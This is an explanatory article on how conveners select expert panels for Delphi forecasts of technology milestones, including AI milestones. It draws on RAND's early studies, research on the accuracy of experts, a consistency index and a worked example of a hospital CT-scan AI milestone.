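# Choosing experts for Delphi forecasts of technology milestones when expertise is thin or divided

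## What is a Delphi panel, and why does it matter who sits on it?

A Delphi study produces a forecast from a group of experts without having them meet. The convener, the person or team that runs the study, picks a panel and sends every member the same questions. The panellists answer without knowing who else said what. The convener then sends everyone a summary of the answers and invites them to reconsider. After a few rounds, the convener reports the panel's final answers, usually as a median (the middle answer) with a measure of the spread.

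The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s, partly to make better technological forecasts. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) report in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* that medicine has been its biggest user since the 1980s, for tasks such as writing clinical guidelines. A technology forecast, unlike a clinical guideline, can eventually be checked against what happened. It usually answers a milestone question, which asks for the probability that a precisely defined technical event will happen by a stated date, such as an AI system performing a particular task by 2035. Nobody can look up the answer in advance, so the convener asks people who might know, and the forecast depends on who those people are.

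### One question from start to finish

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes three basic features of the Delphi method. The convener keeps individual opinions anonymous, gives the group controlled feedback on its answers over several rounds, and expresses the group's opinion as a statistic. Counting the rounds and the feedback separately makes four features.

An old question about genetics illustrates all four. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) published the detailed workings for a few of the items they had put to a RAND panel on scientific breakthroughs. In the first round, they asked the panellists to list inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They condensed the replies into 49 items, including chemical control over heredity.

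In the second round, each panellist spread a probability over a series of time intervals in which the event might happen. From these answers, Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each person gave the event a 50% chance of having happened. (A milestone question works the other way, giving a year and asking for the probability.) The median of these years was 1993, and the middle half ran from 1982 to 2033.

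In the third round, the researchers told the panel that it agreed hereditary defects would become correctable but disagreed about when. They asked for a new 50% year, and for a reason from anyone whose date was notably early or late. The median moved to 2000, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1989 to 2015. In the fourth round, they passed on the majority view that it would happen by 2000, along with the best argument from those who thought it would take longer or never happen. This minority argued that correcting a hereditary defect would mean intervening in the embryo, which couldn't be done in the womb, so somebody would first have to learn to grow a foetus outside it. The median stayed at 2000, and the final range narrowed to 1990–2010.

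Because the responses were anonymous, nobody knew whether the embryo argument came from an eminent biologist or an economist. Gordon and Helmer wanted to protect panellists from the influence of oratory and famous names, though they admitted that the feedback still applied a milder, anonymous social pressure. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) describes how this pressure falls on people whose answers lie outside the middle half, because the convener invites only them to defend or reconsider their view.

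"Controlled" feedback also leaves a good deal to the convener's judgment. After the second round, 39 of the 49 items were still unsettled, and Gordon and Helmer picked 17 to pursue at their own discretion. They chose which reasons to circulate and reworded items that looked ambiguous. The convener also decides when to stop. According to Khodyakov and colleagues, panels usually stop when answers are stable, when they reach a consensus, or after a set number of rounds.

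The narrowing may mean that the panel was learning something. Across the questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. But the wording had often changed between rounds, and so had the panel's membership, so they could only guess at what caused the narrowing.

One of Gordon and Helmer's items, an early AI milestone, shows that a panel can converge on the wrong date. The original version, for the panel on automation, was about computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced it with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median date by which panelists gave such a machine even odds of existing was 1995, then 1990 a round later, with the middle half of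 the answers between 1984 and 2000. Three-quarters of the panel had therefore chosen 2000 or earlier, but no such machine existed by the end of that year.

### Who sat on the early panels

Dalkey and Helmer (1963) say in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that they aimed to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Khodyakov (2023) lists theirs as the first journal article on the method. It describes a Cold War planning experiment that RAND had kept secret for about a decade. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, seven people estimated how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer.

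The seven panelists' first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, and their final answers from 167 to 360, so a hundredfold disagreement shrank to roughly a twofold one. More than half of the panelists came from a single discipline. It is unknown whether seven engineers would have reached a similar range, because nobody ran that panel.

Gordon and Helmer ran a larger study with six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Engineers were the largest group with 20, followed by 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists and 9 social scientists. The other ten were five writers, four operations analysts and one military officer. Participants included Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and the philosopher Carl Hempel.

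Just over half of the panellists worked for RAND, 35 as staff and seven as consultants. Each panellist also received copies of the other panels' questionnaires, and anyone who chose to answer one joined that panel too. In five of the six panels, about a fifth of the participants or fewer answered all four rounds. The population panel's membership changed so much that Gordon and Helmer saw little meaning in comparing its early and late answers.

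They wrote that the questions ranged too widely for any respondent to be equally competent on all of them, and that less informed guesses had diluted the answers of the people who knew the subject. Bernice Brown did much of the recording and analysis for that study. Her later paper, *Delphi Process* (1968), names the choice of panel as one of the method's problems, since a convener could use various grounds to decide who is an expert.

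### A panel is not a sample

Khodyakov and colleagues describe Delphi panellists as "hand-picked". Pollsters draw names at random because they want to describe everyone on a list, whereas a Delphi convener wants to answer a question. Only a few dozen people may be able to help, and there may be no list of them. A random draw from a broader group, such as all computer scientists, would mostly turn up people who have never thought about the question.

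Hand-picking a panel is reasonable, but the result has no margin of error. A random sample does, and it estimates how far another sample of the same size might differ. The range that a Delphi study reports is only the spread of opinion inside the panel, so it doesn't show what a different dozen people would have said. A Delphi study therefore can't support the claim that "AI experts put the chance at 30%." A more accurate summary is "These twelve people, whom the convener chose in this way, ended at a median of 30%," which is useful only if the convener also publishes who the twelve were, or at least their fields and employers.

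The choice of panelists matters most where people rely most on Delphi results. Khodyakov and colleagues note that many disciplines treat a Delphi consensus as empirical evidence, especially when there is no other evidence. Sackman (1974) rejected this view in *Delphi Assessment*. He judged the method by the ordinary standards for experiments, sampling and the use of experts, and concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He allowed that it might have some value as an informal exercise, but otherwise wanted rigorous questionnaires to replace it.

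His argument about sampling is strong against anyone who treats a panel's median as the belief of a profession, but weaker against a convener who claims only to have collected the considered judgment of some named, well-informed people. That convener must still explain why these people were chosen over others, and the early studies included little explanation of this.

### Surveys and tournaments are different things

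Much of the evidence about experts' views on AI comes from studies that did not use the Delphi method, and their numbers do not mean the same thing as Delphi results.

In a one-off expert survey, the researcher writes to a long list of people, such as everyone who published at a certain conference, and each person answers once without seeing anyone else's answer. The spread of the replies therefore fairly reflects how much the respondents disagree. The spread in the last round of a Delphi study does not, because the panellists have seen the median over several rounds. But respondents in a one-off survey never have to face an objection.

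A repeated survey, which asks the same questions again after a year or more, is easily confused with the rounds of a Delphi study. But its respondents do not revise their earlier answers in light of the group's, and they are often different people. If the median date moves by ten years between two surveys, the cause may be developments in the field or a change in who replied. A Delphi convener keeps the rounds close together so that any movement comes from the feedback. Gordon and Helmer left about two months between rounds and worried that even this was too long, since some panellists might have changed their minds just as time passed.

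A forecasting tournament can resemble a Delphi study, because participants may see each other's forecasts and argue about them, but tournament organisers also score every forecaster. They ask many questions that will soon have known answers and compare the forecasts with what happened. After enough questions, they have direct evidence of who forecasts well, and generalists with outstanding records are called superforecasters. A Delphi panel that gives a probability in 2026 for an event by 2040 may have to wait fourteen years before its forecast can be scored. The convener has to choose the panellists long before that, based on other grounds such as their field, publications or reputation.

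### When few people know, and when fields disagree

Those other grounds work adequately when a question belongs to one established field with many people in it, but they work badly in two situations.

Expertise is thin when very few people know enough about a question to count as experts on it. Gordon and Helmer had this problem with their weapons panel. Panellists who knew about current projects had to hold back because of military secrecy, and the others did not know about some of the work they were forecasting. Gordon and Helmer thought a classified version of the study would have produced more items and more reliable dates. Another round of questionnaires could not have fixed this, because the people with the missing knowledge were not on the panel or could not speak freely. The same problem arises in AI whenever a company's staff are not allowed to discuss its newest results.

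Expertise is divided when experts in several fields each know part of what is relevant or interpret the evidence differently. The 1964 study has an example of knowledge split between panels. The population panel expected world population growth to level off, and its members thought food would be one of the main influences. The science panel expected efficient production of synthetic food within forty years. The automation panel doubted that an effective system for distributing food worldwide would arrive until later in the twenty-first century. Gordon and Helmer compared these answers and wondered whether the population forecast would have stayed so optimistic after another round or two of examining the reasons behind it.

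Choosing a panel is harder when expertise is divided, as it is for AI milestones, where people from different fields look at the same evidence and reach different probabilities. Machine learning researchers build and train AI systems, while AI safety researchers study how those systems could go wrong and how to prevent it. Both have a plausible claim to seats on a panel about what AI will be able to do by a certain year, and if they disagree, there is no third group that everyone trusts to settle the question.

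Choosing panelists from a different field does not always change the forecast much, though. Gordon and Helmer asked two of their panels when people would be able to extend their intelligence by linking the brain directly to a computer. The science panel's median was 2020 and the automation panel's was 2010. The middle half of the answers ran from 1990 to "never" in one panel and from 1985 to 2600 in the other, so the ten-year gap between the medians was far smaller than the disagreement within each panel.

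In an invented example of the opposite case, all of the disagreement is between fields. Twelve panellists estimate the probability that AI developers will reach a certain milestone by a given year. Eight are machine learning researchers, who each say 20%, and four are AI safety researchers, who each say 60%. Real colleagues never agree this closely, but the simplification makes the effect of panel composition easy to see. The panel's median is 20% and its mean is about 33%. If the convener had chosen eight safety researchers and four machine learning researchers, the median would have been 60%, even with the same opinions within each field.

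## Who counts as an expert on an event that has never happened?

Before dividing seats between machine learning and AI safety researchers, a convener has to decide who in either field qualifies. Most expert advice is based on experience of the subject. A cardiologist, for example, has treated many heart attacks, and anyone with the records can check how the patients fared. But nobody has experience of a milestone that no AI system has reached, so the convener has to choose people by some other criterion and hope that it correlates with good judgment about when the milestone will be reached.

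Conveners often don't explain how they chose their experts. *Who is an expert for foresight?* (Mauksch, von der Gracht and Gordon, 2020) reviews the ways of identifying experts. It notes that decision-making researchers are suspicious of expertise, whereas people who run foresight exercises often don't question it. Steinbeis SIBE, von der Gracht's business school, adds in a summary titled *how experts become what they are* that it is often unclear how someone came to be called an expert.

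### What conveners look for

The simplest criterion for expertise is time in a job. The convener sets a minimum number of years in a relevant role and checks each candidate's CV. Years in a role measure exposure to a subject, but not how much a person learned from it. In AI, a high minimum also favours people whose experience is mostly with older methods.

Publications and citations measure how much someone has contributed to research and how much notice other researchers took. *Development of a process to disclose amyloid imaging results* describes a Delphi study on how to tell healthy older people the results of brain scans for a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. The study team searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for people with at least three years of publications in one of two relevant fields. They also considered whether each person was the lead or senior author, which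 journals published the work and how often it was cited. Another team could repeat such a search and get much the same list. But it misses anyone who doesn't publish, which in AI may include engineers at the companies building the largest systems. And a long list of papers on one technique doesn't show that the author has thought about when a milestone will arrive.

Some conveners choose experts by institutional standing, inviting professors, heads of laboratories or senior officials. Such a post shows that an organisation trusts someone, and sometimes that they see unpublished results. It also affects how readers receive the forecast. *WHO and artificial intelligence* (2025) examines foresight exercises by the World Health Organization, which had twenty to thirty experts at the Delphi stage. According to the paper, the published lists of experts and affiliations reinforce the documents'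 claim to authority and legitimacy. This effect on readers may be a good reason to invite well-known people, since a ministry might ignore a panel of unknowns, but it has nothing to do with whether they forecast well. Some of them will also work for organisations that would benefit from a particular answer.

Peer nomination measures an expert's reputation among people who know their work. For *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the researchers asked contacts in international food safety networks to name other experts, and collected referrals until they could fill panels of typically 8 to 12 people. This method can find an excellent engineer with no publications, but it will probably miss people whom the nominators don't know or don't respect. In a divided field, the first few contacts may therefore decide which school of thought is represented on the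 panel.

A convener can also combine a publication search with nomination. *Different roles of electromagnetic field experts when giving policy advice* identified the fifty most published authors on electromagnetic fields and health, then asked each to name three to five specialists, and three to five generalists who followed the scientific debate and were well known for giving policy advice. A publication search alone would probably have missed many of the generalists.

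In self-rating, panellists say how well they know each subject. It takes almost no effort and can be done separately for each question, which helps because someone may know a lot about robotics and little about language models. But self-ratings reflect confidence as well as knowledge.

Measuring accuracy is the only direct test of forecasting skill. The convener asks seed questions, whose answers are known or soon will be, and scores the replies. A convener who ignores such scores is assuming that they differ by chance and not because some experts are persistently better, which Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call the Random Expert Hypothesis in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*. However, Bolger and Wright (2016) observe in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future* that there is usually little or no objective evidence of experts' performance outside short-term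 tasks such as forecasting the weather, the stock market or weekly demand. A convener could score panellists on short-term questions about AI, but skill at predicting next year's test results may not carry over to a milestone fifteen years away.

### A panel of 272 specialists in AI risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) combined several of these grounds in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round Delphi study run in late 2025. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. These questions are looser than proper milestone questions but raise the same difficulty, because panellists must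 estimate the probability of events with few or no precedents.

They defined an expert as anyone who knew a great deal about the harms of AI, had worked on them professionally or had contributed research on them. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. The role could be at an AI research laboratory, a governance or safety organisation, a government AI agency or a policy think tank, or it could be a university post focused on AI governance or risk. Peer-reviewed papers and policy documents counted as contributions, as did preprints (papers not yet through peer review) that had circulated widely and that other researchers had taken up. They applied these criteria through screening questions at the start of the survey.

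Almost everyone qualified through their job. Of the 272 panellists, 269 met the role test, 231 met the research test and 228 met both, so only three qualified through research alone. If Saeri and colleagues had required both, they would have lost 44 people, about a sixth of the panel. The subject of the work mattered more than the amount. A career academic who had built AI systems for twenty years without working on governance or risk would have failed both tests. That is reasonable for a study of risk, but it may leave out people who think the risks are small, since they are presumably less likely to spend two years working on them.

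The researchers recruited participants by emailing people from a database compiled from conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asking participants to nominate colleagues, opening a public self-nomination form, and approaching others through professional networks. They could track responses to the direct emails and colleague nominations, where 826 invitations produced 163 completed surveys (20%). If all 163 are among the 272 panellists, then about 109 (40%) came through the public form and professional networks. There is no response rate for this group because nobody counted how many people saw the form but did not respond.

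Each panellist then chose which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose workings people cannot see or interpret. Summing the counts for all 24 risks gives an average of about eight risks per panellist. The study was in effect 24 overlapping, self-selected panels.

For one question, all panellists, regardless of expertise, chose the three risks that worried them most. Unsafe use of AI and overreliance on it ranked eighth on that list but twentieth by severity, as rated by the people who claimed to know the subject. Saeri and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar risks may come to mind too easily, or that the panellists were weighing concerns the severity scale left out. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because the two questions were different.

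Saeri and colleagues say their panellists are not forecasters with a record of accuracy. They chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. They accept that the probabilities may be less well calibrated as a result, meaning that events given a 10% chance may not happen about 10% of the time. In earlier research they cite, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. They add that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that panellists may be especially worried about the risks they work on. Most of the panel (79%) came from Europe or North America.

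The panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are, was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how much the mean might vary with a different draw of similar raters. It doesn't account for the possibility that people who choose to work on dangerous capabilities expect more harm than equally informed people who don't. A larger panel recruited in the same way would have the same possible bias.

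### A panel of forecasters and economists

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) wanted to develop a research agenda for AI forecasting, so they mainly invited people with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting. They also invited two people who had run workshops or planned scenarios about AI. Of the 32 people invited, 15 took part, from universities, government, industry and nonprofit organisations. In the first round, the panellists wrote open answers about which questions and methods researchers should prioritise. In the second, 12 of them scored the resulting list for importance and feasibility.

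An economist who studies technological change could easily qualify for this panel but fail the entry rule of Saeri and colleagues, while a specialist in AI bias could do the reverse. Each selection rule suits its study, because deciding whether to extrapolate trends or survey experts takes knowledge of forecasting, and judging how an AI system might leak private data takes knowledge of AI systems.

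A milestone question needs both kinds of knowledge. An engineer may know which tasks current systems fail at, and a forecaster may know how often confident predictions about other technologies have missed their dates. People who know both well are probably scarce, so expertise on a milestone can be thin even when thousands of people work on AI. Neither team required its panelists to show evidence of accuracy, though someone with years of forecasting experience may have been wrong most of that time. The panel of forecasters produced research priorities instead of dates or probabilities, so nobody can compare the two panels' accuracy.

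### Do these grounds pick out accurate people?

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested several of these grounds against known answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity, from near-beginners to people with decades of experience. They recorded each participant's qualifications, publications and years of relevant work. The participants introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute, and then each privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and the others would do in a test.

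The test had five to ten factual questions in the group's own field. The researchers took the answers from sources such as experimental results that were not yet public. Participants answered alone, saw everyone's estimates, usually discussed them, and then answered again in private.

People's ratings of themselves closely matched others' ratings of them, with a correlation of 0.85 across all the workshops, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Participants with more years of experience got higher ratings in every workshop. But the ratings were a poor guide to who would answer accurately. Burgman and colleagues measured accuracy as distance from the truth, so a negative correlation means that highly rated people did better. The correlations between ratings and this distance ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 for the first answers and from −0.47 to 0.12 for the final ones, and none was statistically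 significant. In nearly every workshop, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as the most respected member's first answers, or more accurate.

Burgman and colleagues conclude from this that peer status can't identify the most accurate people and that only testing can. Their evidence is a little weaker than that. In a workshop of twenty people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from status. Five of the six correlations for the final answers were negative, and their average is about −0.21. But even if that average is real, status would account for less than 5% of the differences in accuracy, which is a weak basis for choosing a panel.

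Later studies point mostly the same way. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their performance showed no clear difference by academic title, employer, age or method of recruitment. Some evidence suggested that the 54 people with at least one publication or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 without, so requiring at least one publication or report may help somewhat. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), participants judged whether published research claims would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. An exploratory analysis found no link between accuracy and education, publications or experience. Numeracy test scores correlated moderately with accuracy, as did people's own ratings of their statistical knowledge. The more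 accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim was outside their expertise.

Most of these tests were about facts that already existed or results that would soon come in. The best-known evidence on longer-range forecasts comes from politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting and checking tens of thousands of predictions by 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. On average, these experts did little better than chance, and simple statistical rules beat them. They did better than a group of undergraduates, so some knowledge helped, but they did no better on their own specialities than on subjects they merely followed. Technology may be more predictable than politics, but after Tetlock's result, anyone who claims that the deepest specialists will give the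 best dates needs to show evidence for it.

In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy examined technology Delphi studies from Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. He concluded that self-rating is an appropriate way to select experts, but that people who rated themselves as top experts tended to be too optimistic. He thought this was because they were involved in the technology and underestimated how hard it is to realise an invention and get people to use it. If he is right, a convener who keeps only the top self-raters will tend to get dates that are too early. The bias might be smaller for a milestone that needs only a laboratory demonstration, because such a milestone doesn't depend on widespread use.

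*Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017) reports a similar pattern. Forecasters whom the researchers had identified as experts on a particular study gave its finding at least a 75% chance of holding up in 63% of their forecasts, compared with 51% for forecasters with only general expertise. The identified experts also had a slightly worse Brier score, a measure of error in probability forecasts on which lower is better (0.61 against 0.52). The interval around that difference just includes zero, so the evidence that they were more optimistic is stronger than the evidence that they were less accurate. They had not rated themselves as top experts, which suggests that being close to the work is enough to make someone hopeful about it.

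In the AI risk panel, expertise could lead to alarm instead of this optimism. Someone who has spent years studying AI-enabled cyberattacks may find it easy to imagine a catastrophe, just as an engineer can easily imagine success. Each would then overestimate the probability of that outcome.

### Testing judgment without the answers

For a milestone in 2040, the convener has no correct answer to score anyone against. James Shanteau, David Weiss and their colleagues proposed a measure of expertise that doesn't need one. As Lee et al. (2012) summarise the theory behind it, experts must be able to tell different cases apart, and they must do so consistently. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index puts the two requirements into a ratio:

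index = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a person's answers vary between cases, and inconsistency is how much they vary when the person judges the same case again. A high index requires high discrimination and low inconsistency. Someone who answers 50% to everything is perfectly consistent but shows no discrimination. Random answers will vary a lot both between cases and between repeats of the same case.

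In the following invented example, three panellists give probabilities for three milestones. A few weeks later, before seeing any feedback, they answer the same questions again. Discrimination here is the variance of a panellist's average answers across the three milestones, and inconsistency is the variance of the two answers to each question, averaged over the three questions.

| Panellist | Milestone A | Milestone B | Milestone C | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
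|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15%, 25% | 35%, 45% | 55%, 65% | 400 | 50 | 8 |
| Ben | 30%, 40% | 35%, 45% | 40%, 50% | 25 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Carl | 55%, 65% | 35%, 45% | 15%, 25% | 400 | 50 | 8 |

Ana's average answers are 20%, 40% and 60%. Their mean is 40%, so their variance is (400 + 0 + 400) ÷ 2 = 400. Her two answers to each question lie 5 points either side of their average, so the variance for each question is 25 + 25 = 50. Her index is 400 ÷ 50 = 8. Ben's answers vary just as much between occasions, but his averages are only 35%, 40% and 45%, so his index is 0.5. The convener learns that Ben barely distinguishes the three milestones, or at least that the variation in his answers hides any distinction he makes.

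Carl also scores 8, although he ranks the milestones in the opposite order to Ana. At least one of them must be wrong about which is most likely, but the index can't show who. It also can't show that a panellist is 30 points too optimistic about every milestone.

Researchers have used such measures in livestock judging, auditing, hiring and medicine, according to Lee et al. Weiss and Shanteau (2007) found that the index captured expertise in arithmetic reasonably well, compared with measures that use the correct answers. But people who do arithmetic have had years of marked exercises, so the ones who answer consistently have usually learned to answer correctly. Forecasters of milestones haven't had that training, and they could be consistent because they hold a fixed opinion.

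Memory is also a practical problem, because a panellist who remembers saying 20% last month will probably say 20% again and look perfectly consistent. The convener could disguise the repeat, for example by first asking for the probability by 2040 and later asking for the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Even so, the index is better for spotting weak answers than for ranking strong candidates, because a very low score suggests that someone's probabilities carry little information, but a high score doesn't show that they are accurate.

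### Why experience teaches so little about one-off events

Experience does produce excellent judgment in some jobs. Daniel Kahneman had long studied the errors of confident professionals, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick judgments were often right. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting such judgment. The environment has to be regular enough for some signs to predict what follows, and the person needs enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs. Larrick and Feiler draw on this work in *Expertise in Decision Making* and also say that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

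Weather forecasters meet both conditions. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day gets 365 results a year, each within hours. If it rains on half the days they gave a 20% chance, they will soon notice and adjust.

A researcher who gives a 20% chance that AI will reach a milestone by 2040 will learn little from the single result. If the milestone doesn't arrive, 5%, 20% or 40% could each have been a good estimate. Asking about ten milestones helps less than it seems to, because one breakthrough or one collapse in funding could speed up or delay all ten. By the time the results are known, the methods the researcher knew may also be out of date.

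Someone can be a superb machine learning researcher and an ordinary forecaster. Researchers who train a model soon find out whether it works, so they get plenty of practice at judging which experiment to try next. They get little such practice at forecasting the dates of distant milestones. Bolger and Wright argue that the quality of people's judgments of uncertainty depends largely on whether the task lets them learn. They add that experts can perform well only if the task matches the work they gained their experience in, and that many studies of expert judgment lack this match. The experts' failures in those studies are therefore partly due to the questions they were asked. Milestone forecasts have the same mismatch, and choosing better experts won't make the task more like their daily work.

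### What specialists still bring

A panel still needs specialists, not just people who score well on numeracy tests. Specialists have facts and reasons that other people lack, and a panel can use these even when the specialist's own probability estimate is poor. A careful generalist could have weighed the embryo argument from the 1964 genetics question, but might never have thought of it. Someone who has built AI systems may know that a system scored high on a test because it had already seen the questions in training.

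There is some evidence that this exchange of knowledge improves forecasts. Bolger and Wright argue that sending panellists one another's reasons, as well as their numbers, is key to getting them to improve their answers. In all six of Burgman and colleagues' workshops, average accuracy improved substantially between the first answers and the last. In a workshop of frog ecologists, the respected members were slightly less accurate than the others at first and clearly more accurate afterwards. Several of the most experienced people improved a great deal after clarifying the questions and considering other opinions. This was one group of 13, and the change could be chance, but it fits the idea that specialists have useful knowledge they don't draw on when asked only for a number.

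When a convener knows in advance which facts matter, specialists can supply them in a written briefing for the convener to check, and people with a record of accuracy can give the probabilities. On a new technology, the convener often doesn't know which facts matter, and a specialist may raise the useful objection only after seeing another panellist make a mistake. Specialists then need to take part in the rounds, although their probabilities don't necessarily have to count for as much as everyone else's. A convener who includes them for their knowledge should also require a written reason with every probability, because a number alone leaves out what only the specialist could have supplied.

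## Which fields should a panel cover, and how should seats be divided?

A convener who chooses specialists for their knowledge must first work out what the panel needs to know. "AI experts" is too vague a category, because most AI milestones depend on more than AI research.

Suppose a panel must estimate the probability that, by the end of 2035, at least 100 hospitals will use an AI system to report on all their CT scans, with no radiologist checking the reports. A radiologist normally reads the scans and writes a report for the patient's doctor.

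### From a question to a list of fields

The convener can start by listing what the milestone requires and who would know about each part. Machine learning researchers know which abnormalities current systems miss and how fast they are improving. Hardware specialists know what it would cost to run such a system on every scan. Radiologists know what a useful report contains besides the diagnosis, such as a comparison with last year's scan. People who work on evaluation and safety know how a system can pass a test and then fail on another hospital's scanners. Health economists can estimate whether a hospital would still save money after insuring itself against the system's mistakes. Generalist forecasters may know none of this, but they would look up how long hospitals took to adopt earlier technologies, and some have a record of accurate forecasts.

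To decide which fields on the list need a seat, the convener can imagine that each field's main uncertainty has been settled and estimate how far the forecast would move. If running the system would cost a few cents per scan on any plausible chip, hardware won't affect the forecast much, and a page of figures in the panel's briefing is enough. If nobody is sure whether regulators would ever allow unsupervised reports, the answer could move the forecast by tens of points, so someone who knows how regulators think should take part in the rounds.

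Forecasts about AI as a whole tend to draw on too few fields. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026) review forecasts of systems that could do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They suggest bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers on complex systems to challenge shared assumptions. They note that the best AI systems often approach the maximum score on a leading test within two years of its release, and that test questions leak into training data. A panel without an expert in AI evaluation might mistake high scores for evidence that a milestone is close.

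### Filling in the nomination worksheet

In *The Delphi Method as a Research Tool*, Okoli and Pawlowski (2004) set out five steps for turning a list of fields into a panel, adapted from guidelines by Delbecq, Van de Ven and Gustafson. They illustrated the steps with a proposed study of e-commerce in sub-Saharan Africa. Their main tool is a Knowledge Resource Nomination Worksheet with three headings: disciplines or skills, organisations, and related literature.

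In step 1, the research team fills in the headings without writing down anyone's name, so that it doesn't overlook a whole class of expert. For the CT question, the worksheet might look like this:

| Discipline or skill | Organisations | Related literature |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for medical images | University laboratories, AI companies | Machine learning conference papers |
| Computing hardware | Chip makers, cloud computing companies | Industry roadmaps, cost studies |
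| Radiology | Hospitals, professional societies | Radiology journals |
| Evaluation and safety | Medical regulators, AI safety institutes | Trial results, incident reports |
| Health economics | Health ministries, insurers | Studies of costs and adoption |
| General forecasting | Forecasting platforms and research groups | Scored records of past forecasts |

A convener who began by listing names rather than fields would probably write down a dozen machine learning researchers and one or two radiologists. They might never think to include a row for evaluation and safety, where AI safety researchers would belong.

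In step 2, the team adds names. Okoli and Pawlowski start with their own contacts but warn that these reflect their personal networks, so they then search each heading separately. They planned to find academics through journal articles, practitioners through national chapters of the Internet Society, and officials through an international directory of telecommunications ministries. The CT convener could search radiology journals and the staff lists of regulators in the same way. Many people will turn up under more than one heading, which does no harm because the three searches are meant to catch those who turn up under only one.

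In step 3, the team contacts these people to ask for further names but doesn't invite anyone yet. It collects biographical details and records who recommended whom. Okoli and Pawlowski expected to have about 200 names by this stage.

In step 4, the team sorts the names into one list per discipline, and a person with several roles can go on several lists. Each team member ranks every list independently, with ties allowed, and the team then reconciles the rankings. In step 5, the team invites people in rank order until the panel is full.

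Okoli and Pawlowski also required at least half of each panel to work in sub-Saharan Africa, so they planned to fill nine of the 18 places with people working there before considering anyone else. The CT convener might likewise reserve half the radiology seats for people whose hospitals already use AI, since other radiologists may know these systems only from articles and sales demonstrations.

The worksheet is better for finding relevant fields than for finding good forecasters. Step 4 ranks people by qualifications such as publications and years in post, which only weakly predicted accuracy in tests by Burgman and others. A convener could keep the first three steps and then rank people by their answers to seed questions, or draw lots among those qualified enough.

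### The trouble with extreme specialists

A panel with one narrow specialist from each row would cover every field, but perhaps nobody on it could judge the whole question. Khodyakov and colleagues report that Olaf Helmer, who helped create the Delphi method, argued in 1949 that "extreme specialists" may not make the best panellists. He preferred people with broad expertise who could see the bigger picture.

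The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests written for people. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe the project's methods, found that the experts' ratings varied considerably. One possible reason they give is that a specialist in language may not know about recent advances in computer vision, and so may underrate AI on questions that include pictures. Many of the questions needed knowledge of both fields, so sending each one to the right specialist would not have solved this.

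The convener can follow Helmer's advice and still choose specialists, by looking within each field for people whose work has overlapped with another field, such as a radiologist who has tested image-reading software or a machine learning researcher who has tried to get a system approved. If each field has a few such people, they can all sit on one panel and follow one another's reasons.

### Splitting the question between panels

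When no expert knows all the fields, the convener may do better to split the question so that each panel answers a part it understands. This works only if the parts separate cleanly. A test question about a picture can't be split into vision and language, but the CT milestone divides naturally into building the system and using it.

A panel of machine learning and evaluation specialists could estimate the probability that, by the end of 2033, an AI system will match radiologists on every kind of CT scan in a large trial. They say 60%. A panel of radiologists, regulators and health economists then assumes that this has happened, and estimates the probability that at least 100 hospitals will rely on such a system by the end of 2035. They say 30%. The convener multiplies the two:

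0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, or 18%

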